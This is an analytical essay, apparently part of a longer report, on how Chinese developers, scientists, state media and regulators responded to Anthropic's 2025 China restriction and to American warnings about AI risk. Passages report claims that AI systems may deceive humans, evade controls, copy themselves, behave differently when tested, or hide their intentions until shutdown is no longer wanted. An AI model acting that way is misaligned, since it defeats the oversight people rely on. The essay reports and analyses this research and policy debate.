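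Many Chinese developers used Claude at work, so the September 2025 restriction was a more immediate problem for them than the future of export controls. On the morning the news reached China, a technology writer on NetEase, a large Chinese portal, remarked that Anthropic had always been very unfriendly towards China but that Claude was unmatched for programming. Many Chinese projects used it, openly or quietly. The writer warned that the makers of popular AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, would now have to consider politics as well as technology.

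The NetEase writer also described the rule as stricter than it was, saying that Anthropic would immediately cut off any company half owned by Chinese investors or Chinese people. The actual test was ownership by companies based in China, not by Chinese individuals. A Chinese citizen who had founded a start-up in California could easily have concluded from the post that Anthropic was excluding people by nationality.

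By early October, Chinese competitors Z.ai and Moonshot were trying to win over the users Anthropic had turned away, according to KrASIA's *Anthropic’s China ban seen as low impact* (2025). Analysts expected the rule to have little effect on Chinese AI development, partly because people in China kept using Claude.

Zixuan Li, who runs Z.ai's subscription for programmers, the GLM Coding Plan, told ChinaTalk in *The Z.ai Playbook* that he had studied AI safety at MIT and done research on alignment. So at least one person competing for Claude's users knew the field that produced many of the American warnings. The interview also covered job losses and how common pessimism about AI is in China.

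BestHub's article *Claude's Exit from China* recommended Chinese substitutes but still listed safety among Claude's strengths. By safety it meant fewer harmful outputs and fewer invented facts, which made the model more reliable, and a programmer can value that without thinking about superintelligence.

Demand for Claude was still strong in June 2026. WIRED's reporters met academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code and were eager to try each new version. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model that month, Chinese users immediately filled social media with their impressions. Qian had found that Chinese software developers overwhelmingly preferred American programming tools, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These accounts don't measure how many developers used Claude. WIRED's reporters were also investigating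 how people get hold of a forbidden product, so they probably met mostly people who wanted it and few developers who had happily switched to Z.ai.

### Alibaba bans Claude Code

Alibaba imposed its own ban in July 2026. An insider confirmed to Caixin that from 10 July employees would have to remove Anthropic's models and tools and use Qoder, Alibaba's own assistant (*Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns*, 2026). Alibaba had put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code*, cited "back-door risks".

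Alibaba acted after reports that Claude Code contained hidden code that could flag users in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. Anthropic admitted this. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar called the code a March experiment against account abuse and distillation, and said stronger safeguards had since replaced it (The Decoder, *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*).

Code that identifies users is less serious than a back door, which usually means a secret way into a computer system. But programmers let Claude Code read their files and run commands on their machines, so a company has good reason to object to any undisclosed functions in the tool. The discovery gave some support to the V2EX user Neoth's suspicion, in September 2025, that Anthropic would secretly treat Chinese users differently, but it did not support Neoth's fears of theft and sabotage.

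Alibaba had other possible motives. Anthropic had accused it of distillation at most a few weeks earlier, and TechRadar's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* (2026) suggested that the ban might also be meant to promote Alibaba's own tool. Large companies often keep competitors' products away from their code. Yao said in his interview that Google did not let him use Claude Code either, which is unlikely to have been a protest against Anthropic's views on China.

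Anthropic's terms already prohibited Alibaba from using Claude, so Alibaba's order that its employees stop using it makes sense only if some of them were using it anyway. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found at about the same time that other Chinese companies, including Ant and ByteDance, still had access to Claude Code.

Developers who kept using Claude after September 2025 evidently trusted it to write good code. Many also accepted the risk that Anthropic would close their accounts, and some must have accepted showing their work to an American company that called China an adversary. Their use of Claude doesn't show that they trusted Anthropic's motives or believed its warnings. The NetEase writer admired Claude despite disliking Anthropic, and Yao still thought Claude was the best model at using tools months after he had left the company over its statements on China.

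Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher, told WIRED that Chinese engineers and policymakers find it much easier than Americans do to use a rival's ideas and products. If so, Claude's quality is enough to explain its popularity in China. A programmer's choice of model is therefore not a safe guide to whether they agree with Amodei about AI. One who switched to a Chinese model may have lost an account, wanted a lower price or worked for Alibaba, and may be just as worried about AI as he is.

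## Chinese scientists who shared the warnings

Several of China's best-known computer scientists believe that people could lose control of AI, and some said so years before the American warnings of 2025. They agree with many of the claims about AI in Amodei's writing and *AI 2027*, but their remedies don't depend on one country staying ahead of another.

### A pause, a shield and a 45-degree line

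Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory that was among the first in China to build large language models. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three Chinese scientists, traces his thinking back to 2015, when he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented a machine from surpassing the human brain and that such a machine could keep improving itself. He was mostly hopeful but admitted he didn't know whether people would meet "angels or devils".

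In 2021 Huang and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI. They traced these dangers to models that nobody can interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to "uncontrollability of consciousness". They seem to have used "consciousness", at least in places, to mean that a system understands its own situation and evades control. Logogram found the paper muddled. Huang and his colleagues call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AGI human values, then say in the next passage that only emulating a whole human brain would work.

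Huang expects AGI in about 2045, nearly two decades later than Amodei. He separates sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from slow ones that are hard to measure, such as pollution from fertiliser. He considers the flood of poor AI-generated text a slow danger. Unlike Amodei, he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. In mid-2025 he attributed the absence of GPT-5 to the letter, which is implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

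In the same interview, Huang said the right response to AI risk was to speed up defences, arguing that people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. This is consistent with a pause only if defenders would use the pause to catch up. He has also called for as much investment in handling the risks as in development, but doubts that anyone would provide it. According to Logogram, his own academy has also done little safety research.

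Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States, has put more of his institution's work behind his warnings. In 2024 he proposed a "45-degree law," under which the line on a graph of safety against capability should rise at 45 degrees. His point is that safety research has fallen behind, though the angle has no exact meaning because safety and capability have no common unit. He proposes that developers first train a model to behave roughly as intended, then add methods for inspecting and correcting it, and finally add methods by which the model examines its own actions and values. Logogram thought this was a list of promising research areas rather than a plan.

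Zhou's laboratory has since tried to turn the slogan into tests. *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, describes a framework that Concordia AI and the laboratory published in July 2025. The framework sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes supervision. The laboratory evaluated 18 leading models against the framework's warning signs. By the spring of 2026 Zhou was also chairing a standards group on AI safety, where he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou's rule would apply to both the leader and the follower, whereas Amodei hoped an American lead would provide time to work on safety.

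### Technical doubts about AGI

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped found the field of AI in China in 1978, told a conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots came close to human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". In his account, the first generation of AI followed rules and was too rigid, the second learns from data and is neither robust nor explainable, and a third would have to combine knowledge with data. He wanted laws against deliberate misuse, such as fraud with faked video, and thorough evaluation to prevent accidents.

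Zhang also thinks people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and he sees a conflict between intelligence and obedience that better engineering may not remove. Logogram points out that he has a commercial interest too, because he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells security technology for AI. Chinese critics were suspicious of Anthropic for the same reason, but a commercial interest is not conclusive in either case.

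Other Chinese scientists doubt that today's methods will produce AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, argues that language models use huge amounts of data to learn narrow tasks, whereas general intelligence would have to manage many tasks with little data. He still wants China to build AGI, but by a different route. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of AGI but gave the problem a medium-to-low priority because it thought the problem was unlikely to arise soon.

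Someone who holds these views can dismiss *AI 2027* without distrusting its American forecasters. Someone who takes the danger of AI seriously can also dismiss it as political. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an episode of an American podcast that Anthropic sponsors, reports a conversation with an unnamed Chinese professor who has published extensively on AI safety. He said that he and his colleagues did not read *AI 2027*, which he called "too political", or swap estimates of the probability of doom over lunch, and he asked whether Americans really did that. Because he took the danger seriously enough to work on it, a Chinese reader's rejection of that scenario is poor evidence that the reader thinks AI is harmless.

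### Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan

Andrew Yao (姚期智) is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves: "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He thought the destruction could come from the nature of the machine or from malicious people. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, quotes the speech. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records another of his warnings, that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI is an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence and is looking for Chinese allies, so it may have an interest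 in emphasising such warnings, but the 2024 speech was blunt in its own right.

Yao's sentence is more alarming than anything in Amodei's two essays about the dangers and the chips, though it is conditional and gives no date. His remedy is agreement between scientists and between states. He is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western experts have issued joint statements since 2023.

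Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might lead to human extinction. He argued that people had not yet learned to protect themselves from AI that exploits their weaknesses, and had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. That year he also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He has supported a pause, which Amodei considered unrealistic between the superpowers without stronger evidence of danger, and has put his effort into the international bodies that might arrange one. In March 2026 he chaired a meeting of more than 50 experts planning a report on frontier AI risks, with Xue Lan among the advisers, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

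Xue Lan is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua and an external adviser to China's cabinet, the State Council. He and Yao helped write a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". He also led the drafting of a Chinese paper that treats AI safety as a global public good, something every country benefits from whoever pays for it. He differs from the American authors mainly in his attention to poorer countries. At a Tsinghua forum he presented a draft index of how well countries can develop and use AI, and the university reported that speakers there wanted help for countries that lag behind. This concern is largely absent from the American texts of 2025, which are mostly about keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands.

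### An association without a staff

Xue and Yao were also prominent in China's answer to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the US and other countries had founded. The China AI Safety and Development Association held its first event on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists its eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
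- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- two bodies under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development

The website named ten experts but no director.

The British institute started with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests AI models itself. When Singer and colleagues studied the Chinese association four months after its launch, they found that it had no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Some of its members test models, but the association mainly represents China in talks abroad. Singer and colleagues thought Beijing supported it largely to gain a part in those talks. They also believed that the people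 who had built it were sincerely worried about catastrophe and had spent years working towards such a body.

The association seems to have adjusted its message for foreigners. Its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese, and its website existed only in English. The document it presented in Paris differs less between the two languages. In the English text, the association asks for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. In the Chinese text, it asks for early warnings without mentioning thresholds, but still refers to catastrophic and existential risks.

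Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now works at Tsinghua, introduced the association in an English article for the South China Morning Post. She wanted the leading AI powers to cooperate against catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended open-source models, which anyone can download and run, granting that they may be easier to misuse but arguing that openness helped people find faults. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian Turing Award winner, had warned that making ever more powerful models public could end in disaster. Fu's view suits Chinese companies, which publish many of the best open models, but many American researchers also hold it.

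### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about how their models work, and advance research on frontier safety. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to take part in international discussions, and the number of signatories rose to 22. CAICT published 43 common practices for carrying out the promises, but Concordia AI found the practices too general to show what any one company did.

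China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Western readers misunderstand this pledge, and that *anquan* in it means above all the political security of the state. Ten of the 17 companies contributed to standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. These standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions every month. China Media Project also asked three approved chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models answered with praise for government policy and named no programmes.

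Given the standards, much of the promised testing probably concerns forbidden opinions. But the first version of the pledge also mentioned frontier research on AI agents and robots, which has little to do with such opinions. The July revision makes the pledge harder to defend. It commits the companies to preventing risks in "frontier fields" and to assessing misuse more closely, but it no longer mentions agents or robots and doesn't say what the frontier risks are.

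By 2026, outsiders still had little to check the promises against. The Cognitive Revolution reported that five of ten Chinese companies published safety evaluations. The Chinese companies that had signed a separate international pledge made at the 2024 Seoul summit had not published the risk frameworks it required. The podcast's host thought that people in China regarded such standards as the government's job. That may explain the missing documents, but without them outsiders have no way of knowing what a company would do if its model proved dangerous.

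### Hinton in Shanghai

Many of these people met in Shanghai in July 2025 at the World AI Conference. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, spoke there on what appears to have been his first visit to China. He compared people who build superintelligence to someone who keeps a tiger cub and must either train it never to kill or get rid of it. He said AI is too useful to get rid of, so countries should work together on training it not to want power. He did not expect them to cooperate on cyberattacks, where their interests conflict, but he said no government wants AI to take over. He also thought countries could share methods for making AI benevolent without revealing how they made it more intelligent.

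Hinton's proposal avoids part of Amodei's objection to a pause, since neither side would have to slow down or trust the other to do so. It depends on his assumption that the two kinds of method can be separated, which may be false. Reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model both more obedient and more capable.

Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. The official reports of the meetings mention safety and human control but not which dangers the participants discussed. Concordia AI's account covers this official welcome but not the online reaction to Hinton, and the welcome is not evidence of opinion on Weibo or Zhihu.

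A speech by Zheng Nanning may have mattered more inside China. Zheng, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, had briefed the Politburo on AI in April and had not previously been vocal about frontier risks. He warned that once AI controlled its own training, it might "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that a company or country that deployed AI faster might gain a temporary strategic advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. *AI 2027* draws almost the same lesson from its fictional race. But only one of Zheng's slides dealt with safety and governance.

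Just before the conference, from 22 to 25 July, the scientists' dialogues held their fourth meeting, in Shanghai. Its Shanghai Consensus said there was growing evidence that future AI systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". It called on developers to give assurances of safety, on states to agree on red lines that others could verify, and on funders to support AI that is safe by design. Earlier statements had placed the danger mainly in the future, but this one said some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' controls. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhu Yibo (a founder of the AI company Stepfun) and researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also names Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua.

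Dan Hendrycks, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with two co-authors, signed as well. One of those co-authors, Eric Schmidt, spoke at the conference and called for red lines and US-China cooperation. This was consistent with their paper, but a Chinese reader who knew them only as advocates of Western leadership in AI would have had an incomplete view of their position.

### The autumn statements

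Two larger appeals followed. In September, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Its signatories include the head of an interpretability team at OpenAI. The appeal repeated a demand that Yao, Xue, Fu and Zhang had made in Shanghai.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, went further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as Chinese signatories. The institute also lists a company executive named Peng Zhang, probably the head of Zhipu. Nearly 65,000 people had signed when the institute published its newsletter.

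Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were again among the scientists who drew up the next IDAIS statement, in London, on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The same few Chinese names head these statements, so the series is good evidence of what those people think but not of a wider movement.

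### Counting safety papers

The growth of technical research is better evidence that concern has spread beyond this circle. In May 2024 Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety and identified 11 key research groups. By mid-2026 its database showed 50 to 60 a month, according to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host guessed that the US and other English-speaking countries produced between 50 and a few hundred a month.

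Chinese researchers have studied whether AI systems can copy themselves, whether models behave differently when they detect a test, and whether models deceive their users. Speakers at the July 2026 launch of a safety hub at Tsinghua credited American and British groups such as METR and Redwood Research as inspiration, so they had clearly read more of the American work than its most famous scenario.

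The counts need some caution because Concordia AI belongs to the field it measures. Its chief executive signed the Shanghai Consensus, and it wrote the risk framework with Zhou's laboratory. Concordia's definition of safety research also includes work on jailbreaks (tricks that make a model break its rules) and on tracing where AI-generated content comes from. Researchers can study either without believing that AI will ever escape control. The figures also don't show whether safety's share of Chinese AI research has grown, because the total number of AI papers has risen too.

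### Speaking for China or for themselves

Most of the remarks Logogram collected from Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo were in Chinese, and many were made to Chinese audiences and never promoted abroad. Logogram uses this to answer the objection that Chinese scientists express concern about AI mainly to impress foreigners. The answer is persuasive for these three, but weaker for the association, which Beijing seems to have backed for largely diplomatic reasons, and for statements drafted with foreigners present.

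A Chinese audience doesn't guarantee sincerity either. Logogram suspects that some experts talk about AI safety to join a global class of farsighted scientists, especially those who took up the subject recently and have done little work on it. By that test, Zhou is more convincing than someone who has only signed a statement, because Zhou's laboratory funds safety research. Yao's speech about elimination also went well beyond what diplomacy required. A few words about balancing development and safety would have satisfied an official who wanted China to seem responsible.

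The charge that these scientists are unrepresentative is harder to answer. Singer and colleagues describe the association's view as a minority position in policy circles, where the main concerns are development and competitiveness. A year later, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), leading Chinese laboratories still generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules, and regulators were mainly concerned with political content. Several people told Asia Society that American chip controls made this worse by leaving less computing power for safety tests. Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, but specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that he meant misaligned AI.

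The scientists who speak abroad are also unusually senior, and many have studied or worked in the United States. They have more access to officials than an ordinary Alibaba engineer, and less reason to worry about releasing the next model. At the 2025 conference where Hinton spoke, 16 of more than 100 smaller forums dealt with AI safety and governance, one more than the year before.

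## State-linked media and official statements

Chinese officials and the outlets they control paid little attention to the American essays on AI risk in 2025. But they reacted when Anthropic cut off Chinese-owned companies in September and when it accused Chinese state hackers in November. That year, Chinese regulators and leaders also described several of the same dangers in their own documents.

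### How close each outlet is to the state

People's Daily is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and it publishes Global Times, a tabloid with a nationalist tone. Xinhua, the national news agency, belongs to the State Council. The Party's propaganda department oversees CGTN, a foreign-language television network, and China Daily, an English-language newspaper. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs Science and Technology Daily. The Party controls senior appointments at all six, so none of them is likely to publish a view the leadership would object to. But they print a great deal that no leader has read, and a column in a ministry's newspaper carries much less weight than an editorial in People's Daily.

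The Paper, the Shanghai site that republished AI Era's summary of *AI 2027*, belongs to a state-owned newspaper group but competes commercially for readers. Guancha is privately owned. It has to obey the censors, and its nationalism suits the government, but its columns aren't official statements. Two of its columns in February 2026 disagreed about Anthropic, one treating the company as hypocritical and the other as consistent.

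CGAIG, the Fudan centre, is harder to classify. It launched on 26 July 2025 at the opening ceremony of the World AI Conference, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) presents it as one of the conference's highlights. The university's president leads it, according to Fudan University's *Fudan Just Launched the Global AI Governance Hub* (2025). A year later CGAIG thanked "national and Shanghai authorities" for their strong support. That makes it closer to the government than an ordinary university department, although its researchers publish under their own names. These outlets also share material. CGAIG's website carries Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong, so readers may find the same academic's opinion on both a private site and a state-backed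 one.

### First replies to Anthropic's restriction

In an article for AI Frontiers, Duff found very little state-linked coverage of the four essays he studied. The Paper ran pieces on *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology*, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. He cited no coverage from People's Daily, Xinhua, Global Times or CGTN. He may have missed articles, but a campaign against the essays in the main official outlets would have been hard to overlook.

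China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded to Anthropic's restriction on Chinese-owned companies within a day, because a reporter from the French news agency AFP asked about it at a press conference. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said he was not familiar with the specifics, but that China objected to "politicizing trade and sci-tech issues" and to turning them into tools and weapons (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 5, 2025*, 2025). He had begun his answer to a question about Mexican tariffs in the same way, so the opening is not evidence of what the ministry knew.

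Two days later, CGTN's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* (2025) reported the rule neutrally, drawing partly on AFP. It explained the 50% ownership test and quoted a lawyer who expected the immediate commercial effect to be modest. The only hint of criticism, apart from Guo's reply, was an unrelated closing paragraph on Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors. CGTN did not suggest that the company was using safety as a pretext.

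### The column of 13 September

Science and Technology Daily was more hostile. It published *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry* (Liang and Hu, 2025) in "Clear Voice", a new column its editors had created to correct misconceptions about international cooperation in science.

Liang and Hu described Anthropic's announcement as ideologically charged and objected that it was "falsely accusing foreign entities" of using American technology for military and intelligence purposes. Anthropic, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*, said that Chinese-controlled companies "could use our capabilities" to build products that ultimately serve an adversary's military. It was warning of a possibility, based on Chinese laws that can compel companies to cooperate. Liang and Hu did not discuss those laws.

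They also left open whether the company had acted on its own initiative or under political pressure. Either way, they saw the rule as part of a wider American effort to suppress Chinese technology, and they urged companies like Anthropic not to become pawns in the "politicization, instrumentalization, and weaponization" of the subject. Guo had used the same three nouns in his reply of 5 September, as translated by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The phrase is standard in Chinese diplomacy, so Liang and Hu didn't need an instruction to use it, but their column shows how easily a ministry newspaper can expand on a spokesman's statement.

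Most of the column argued that the restriction would fail. Liang and Hu wrote that Chinese companies had DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen and believed in technological self-reliance. They cited a ranking by LMArena, a testing site created by University of California researchers, in which Chinese open-source models had beaten similar products from Google and Meta. They did not compare the Chinese models with Claude, the model Anthropic was withholding. They relied on a comment by an anonymous Reddit user, who called the ban a "nothingburger", for the claim that American pressure only makes China more inventive.

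Liang and Hu also thought the US was hurting itself. They argued that American companies slowed innovation by keeping their models closed to protect a national advantage. They also said that by leaving the Chinese market, Anthropic would lose hundreds of millions of dollars and experience with a huge range of industrial uses. The claim about lost money fits poorly with their first argument, because if Chinese-owned companies had already stopped relying on American AI, Anthropic would not have had hundreds of millions of dollars to lose from them.

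The column does not discuss whether advanced AI is dangerous. This omission is less significant than it might seem, because Anthropic's notice did not mention AI escaping control either. It matters more where Liang and Hu praise open models, because they describe only the benefits of openness and not that anyone can remove these models' safeguards with further training.

Their newspaper had no general policy of denying the danger. Two weeks later, it reported on a new government framework for AI safety in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, which Lin (2025) opened by saying that AI had brought "unprecedented opportunities and growing risks".

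### The reply to the espionage report

On 14 November, the day after Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage, Bloomberg asked China's foreign ministry for comment. Spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics, called the accusation groundless and without evidence, and said China rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025).

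Exactly a year earlier, Lin had responded to an American accusation that Chinese state hackers had broken into telephone companies. *China refutes US intelligence accusations of hacking* (Xin, 2024), published in Global Times, reports that he said China opposed "spreading China-related disinformation out of political agenda". The new case involved the use of AI, but the ministry's answer was not visibly different.

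Lin had a point about the evidence, since Anthropic had not published its grounds for blaming the Chinese state. But someone unfamiliar with the details of an accusation can't know that it is groundless. He also did not address the report's account of how much of the attack the AI had carried out by itself. Whoever was responsible, Chinese banks and ministries have as much reason as American ones to want to know that.

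### What Chinese leaders and regulators wrote about the danger

Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke about AI risk at Davos on 21 January 2025, before Amodei published his essay on DeepSeek. The official summary is the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). Ding compared AI to a car on an expressway, where the driver won't feel safe accelerating unless the brakes work. He said that China would not engage in "excessive international competition", and that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted the United Nations to play a central role in setting the rules, as in nuclear safety and biosecurity, so that AI would not become a "Pandora's box".

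The summary doesn't contain the phrase "loss of control". China Daily came closer with a Pandora's box "of uncontrollable risks", but that appears to be the newspaper's paraphrase. The rhino in Ding's answer stood for the race between countries rather than the technology, and *AI 2027* expresses a similar concern about the race. Ding, however, compared safety measures to brakes that let a driver go faster.

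Premier Li Qiang announced the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) at the World AI Conference on 26 July, a few days after the White House released its own AI plan (ANSI, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance*, 2025). The Chinese plan has 13 points. Its introduction refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges", but the first five points are about developing AI and spreading its use. Point 10 covers safety and recommends risk assessments, a testing system, graded management, emergency responses and research to make AI easier to interpret.

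The plan does not mention loss of control, catastrophe or superintelligence. The nearest term is "controllability", which appears twice, both times in a list of desirable qualities. The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong* (可控), is nearly as broad as *anquan*. Chinese officials use it for systems that people can stop and for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. The first meaning is more likely in a plan addressed to the whole world, but the plan does not specify which one applies.

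The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released on 15 September, is much more specific. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, explain that two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, issued it. One of them writes technical standards and the other responds to computer emergencies. Experts from universities, laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to the framework, which isn't binding.

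An appendix of principles for trustworthy AI puts human control first, calling for a control system at critical stages "to ensure that humans retain the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations" it proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control", presumably ways to shut a system down at once. Neither measure would be enough in the scenario of *AI 2027*, where the AI hides its intentions until nobody wants to shut it down. But the appendix does treat a system that people can't stop as a problem engineers should prepare for.

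The framework also uses "loss of control" in a different sense. The drafters warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", meaning that terrorists might learn from an AI system how to make such weapons. They proposed keeping sensitive material out of the training data. Amodei had raised the same danger when he criticised DeepSeek's model in February. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) observes that Chinese writing had no established definition of "loss of control" as applied to AI. It distinguishes between a machine ceasing to work according to rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to manage it.

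The framework also contradicts the column that Liang and Hu had published two days earlier. The framework's drafters warned that a flaw in an open model can spread to every product built on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models. The drafters proposed a weak remedy, asking for little more than better assessment of how flaws spread.

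Sheehan and Singer think the framework was written mainly to be used in China rather than to impress foreign readers. The regulator released it during China's cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was about to meet, and the first version had already led to technical standards. Ten days later, the standards body invited organisations to help draft a formal system for grading AI risks. Still, the framework covers nearly thirty risks without showing which matter most to the Party. China's binding AI rules have so far mainly addressed political content, and Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing gives development more weight than risk in both practice and rhetoric.

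### Rejecting Anthropic and accepting the danger

These positions are compatible because the American texts make two claims, that advanced AI is dangerous and that the US should lead. The framework accepted part of the first claim, while Liang and Hu attacked a measure based on the second. A Chinese official who fears an uncontrollable AI has no reason to conclude that American companies should build it first. Ding proposed rules under the United Nations, and the framework proposed standards and tests under a Chinese regulator.

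Sheehan and Singer write that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. The Chinese government already censors chatbots for political errors, so it has a sincere interest in preventing this, independent of Amodei's warnings. But Chinese officials may count as a loss of control something that Amodei would call free speech.

The statements also come from different offices. A spokesman answers an accusation against China in two or three sentences, usually in stock phrases, and would not normally add that the accuser is right about the technology. The standards body consults engineers for months, and its experts can adopt foreign ideas without crediting an American company. On 13 November, the day Anthropic published its espionage report, China Daily ran a long article on the framework, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). An expert named Hong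 told the newspaper that China was responding to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI and AI for good". He was probably Hong Yanqing, the law professor whose explanation of the framework, quoted by Sheehan and Singer, welcomed the arrival of "existential risks" in Chinese policy.

This separation causes a problem when the evidence of danger comes from the company that Beijing objects to. The espionage report contained information that would have been useful to the regulators who had just written about AI and cyber risks, but their government publicly dismissed the report as a smear.

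### Science and Technology Daily again, in 2026

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper describing two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US is 12 to 24 months ahead of China and sets the rules for AI. In the other, the two countries are roughly level. Anthropic wanted the first and recommended tighter chip controls, penalties for distillation and more promotion of American AI abroad.

Staff at Science and Technology Daily replied on 10 June with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). They discussed Anthropic's motives rather than the merits of the proposals. In their view, the company wanted to belittle Chinese developers, weaken its competitors and sell more abroad. They noted that it had advertised for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year. They also cited a price comparison in which its models cost two to three times as much as OpenAI's and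 dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's, and advised it to lower its prices.

The prices make a commercial motive plausible, but they are irrelevant to whether the proposals would make the world safer. The reporters also complained that a technology company should not be advising its government. Chinese technology companies also advise their government, and Alibaba and Huawei had helped write the safety framework.

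In September 2025 the newspaper had blamed ideology and American policy, and by June 2026 it blamed Anthropic's fear of cheaper rivals. Liang Yilian co-wrote the first article and edited the second, so the continuity between them may be due as much to one editor as to a decision in the ministry. In the second article, the reporters also ignored the proposal for a coordinated pause that Anthropic had published six days earlier, although it was the company's most direct warning yet about AI that builds its own successors.

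### The Fudan analyses

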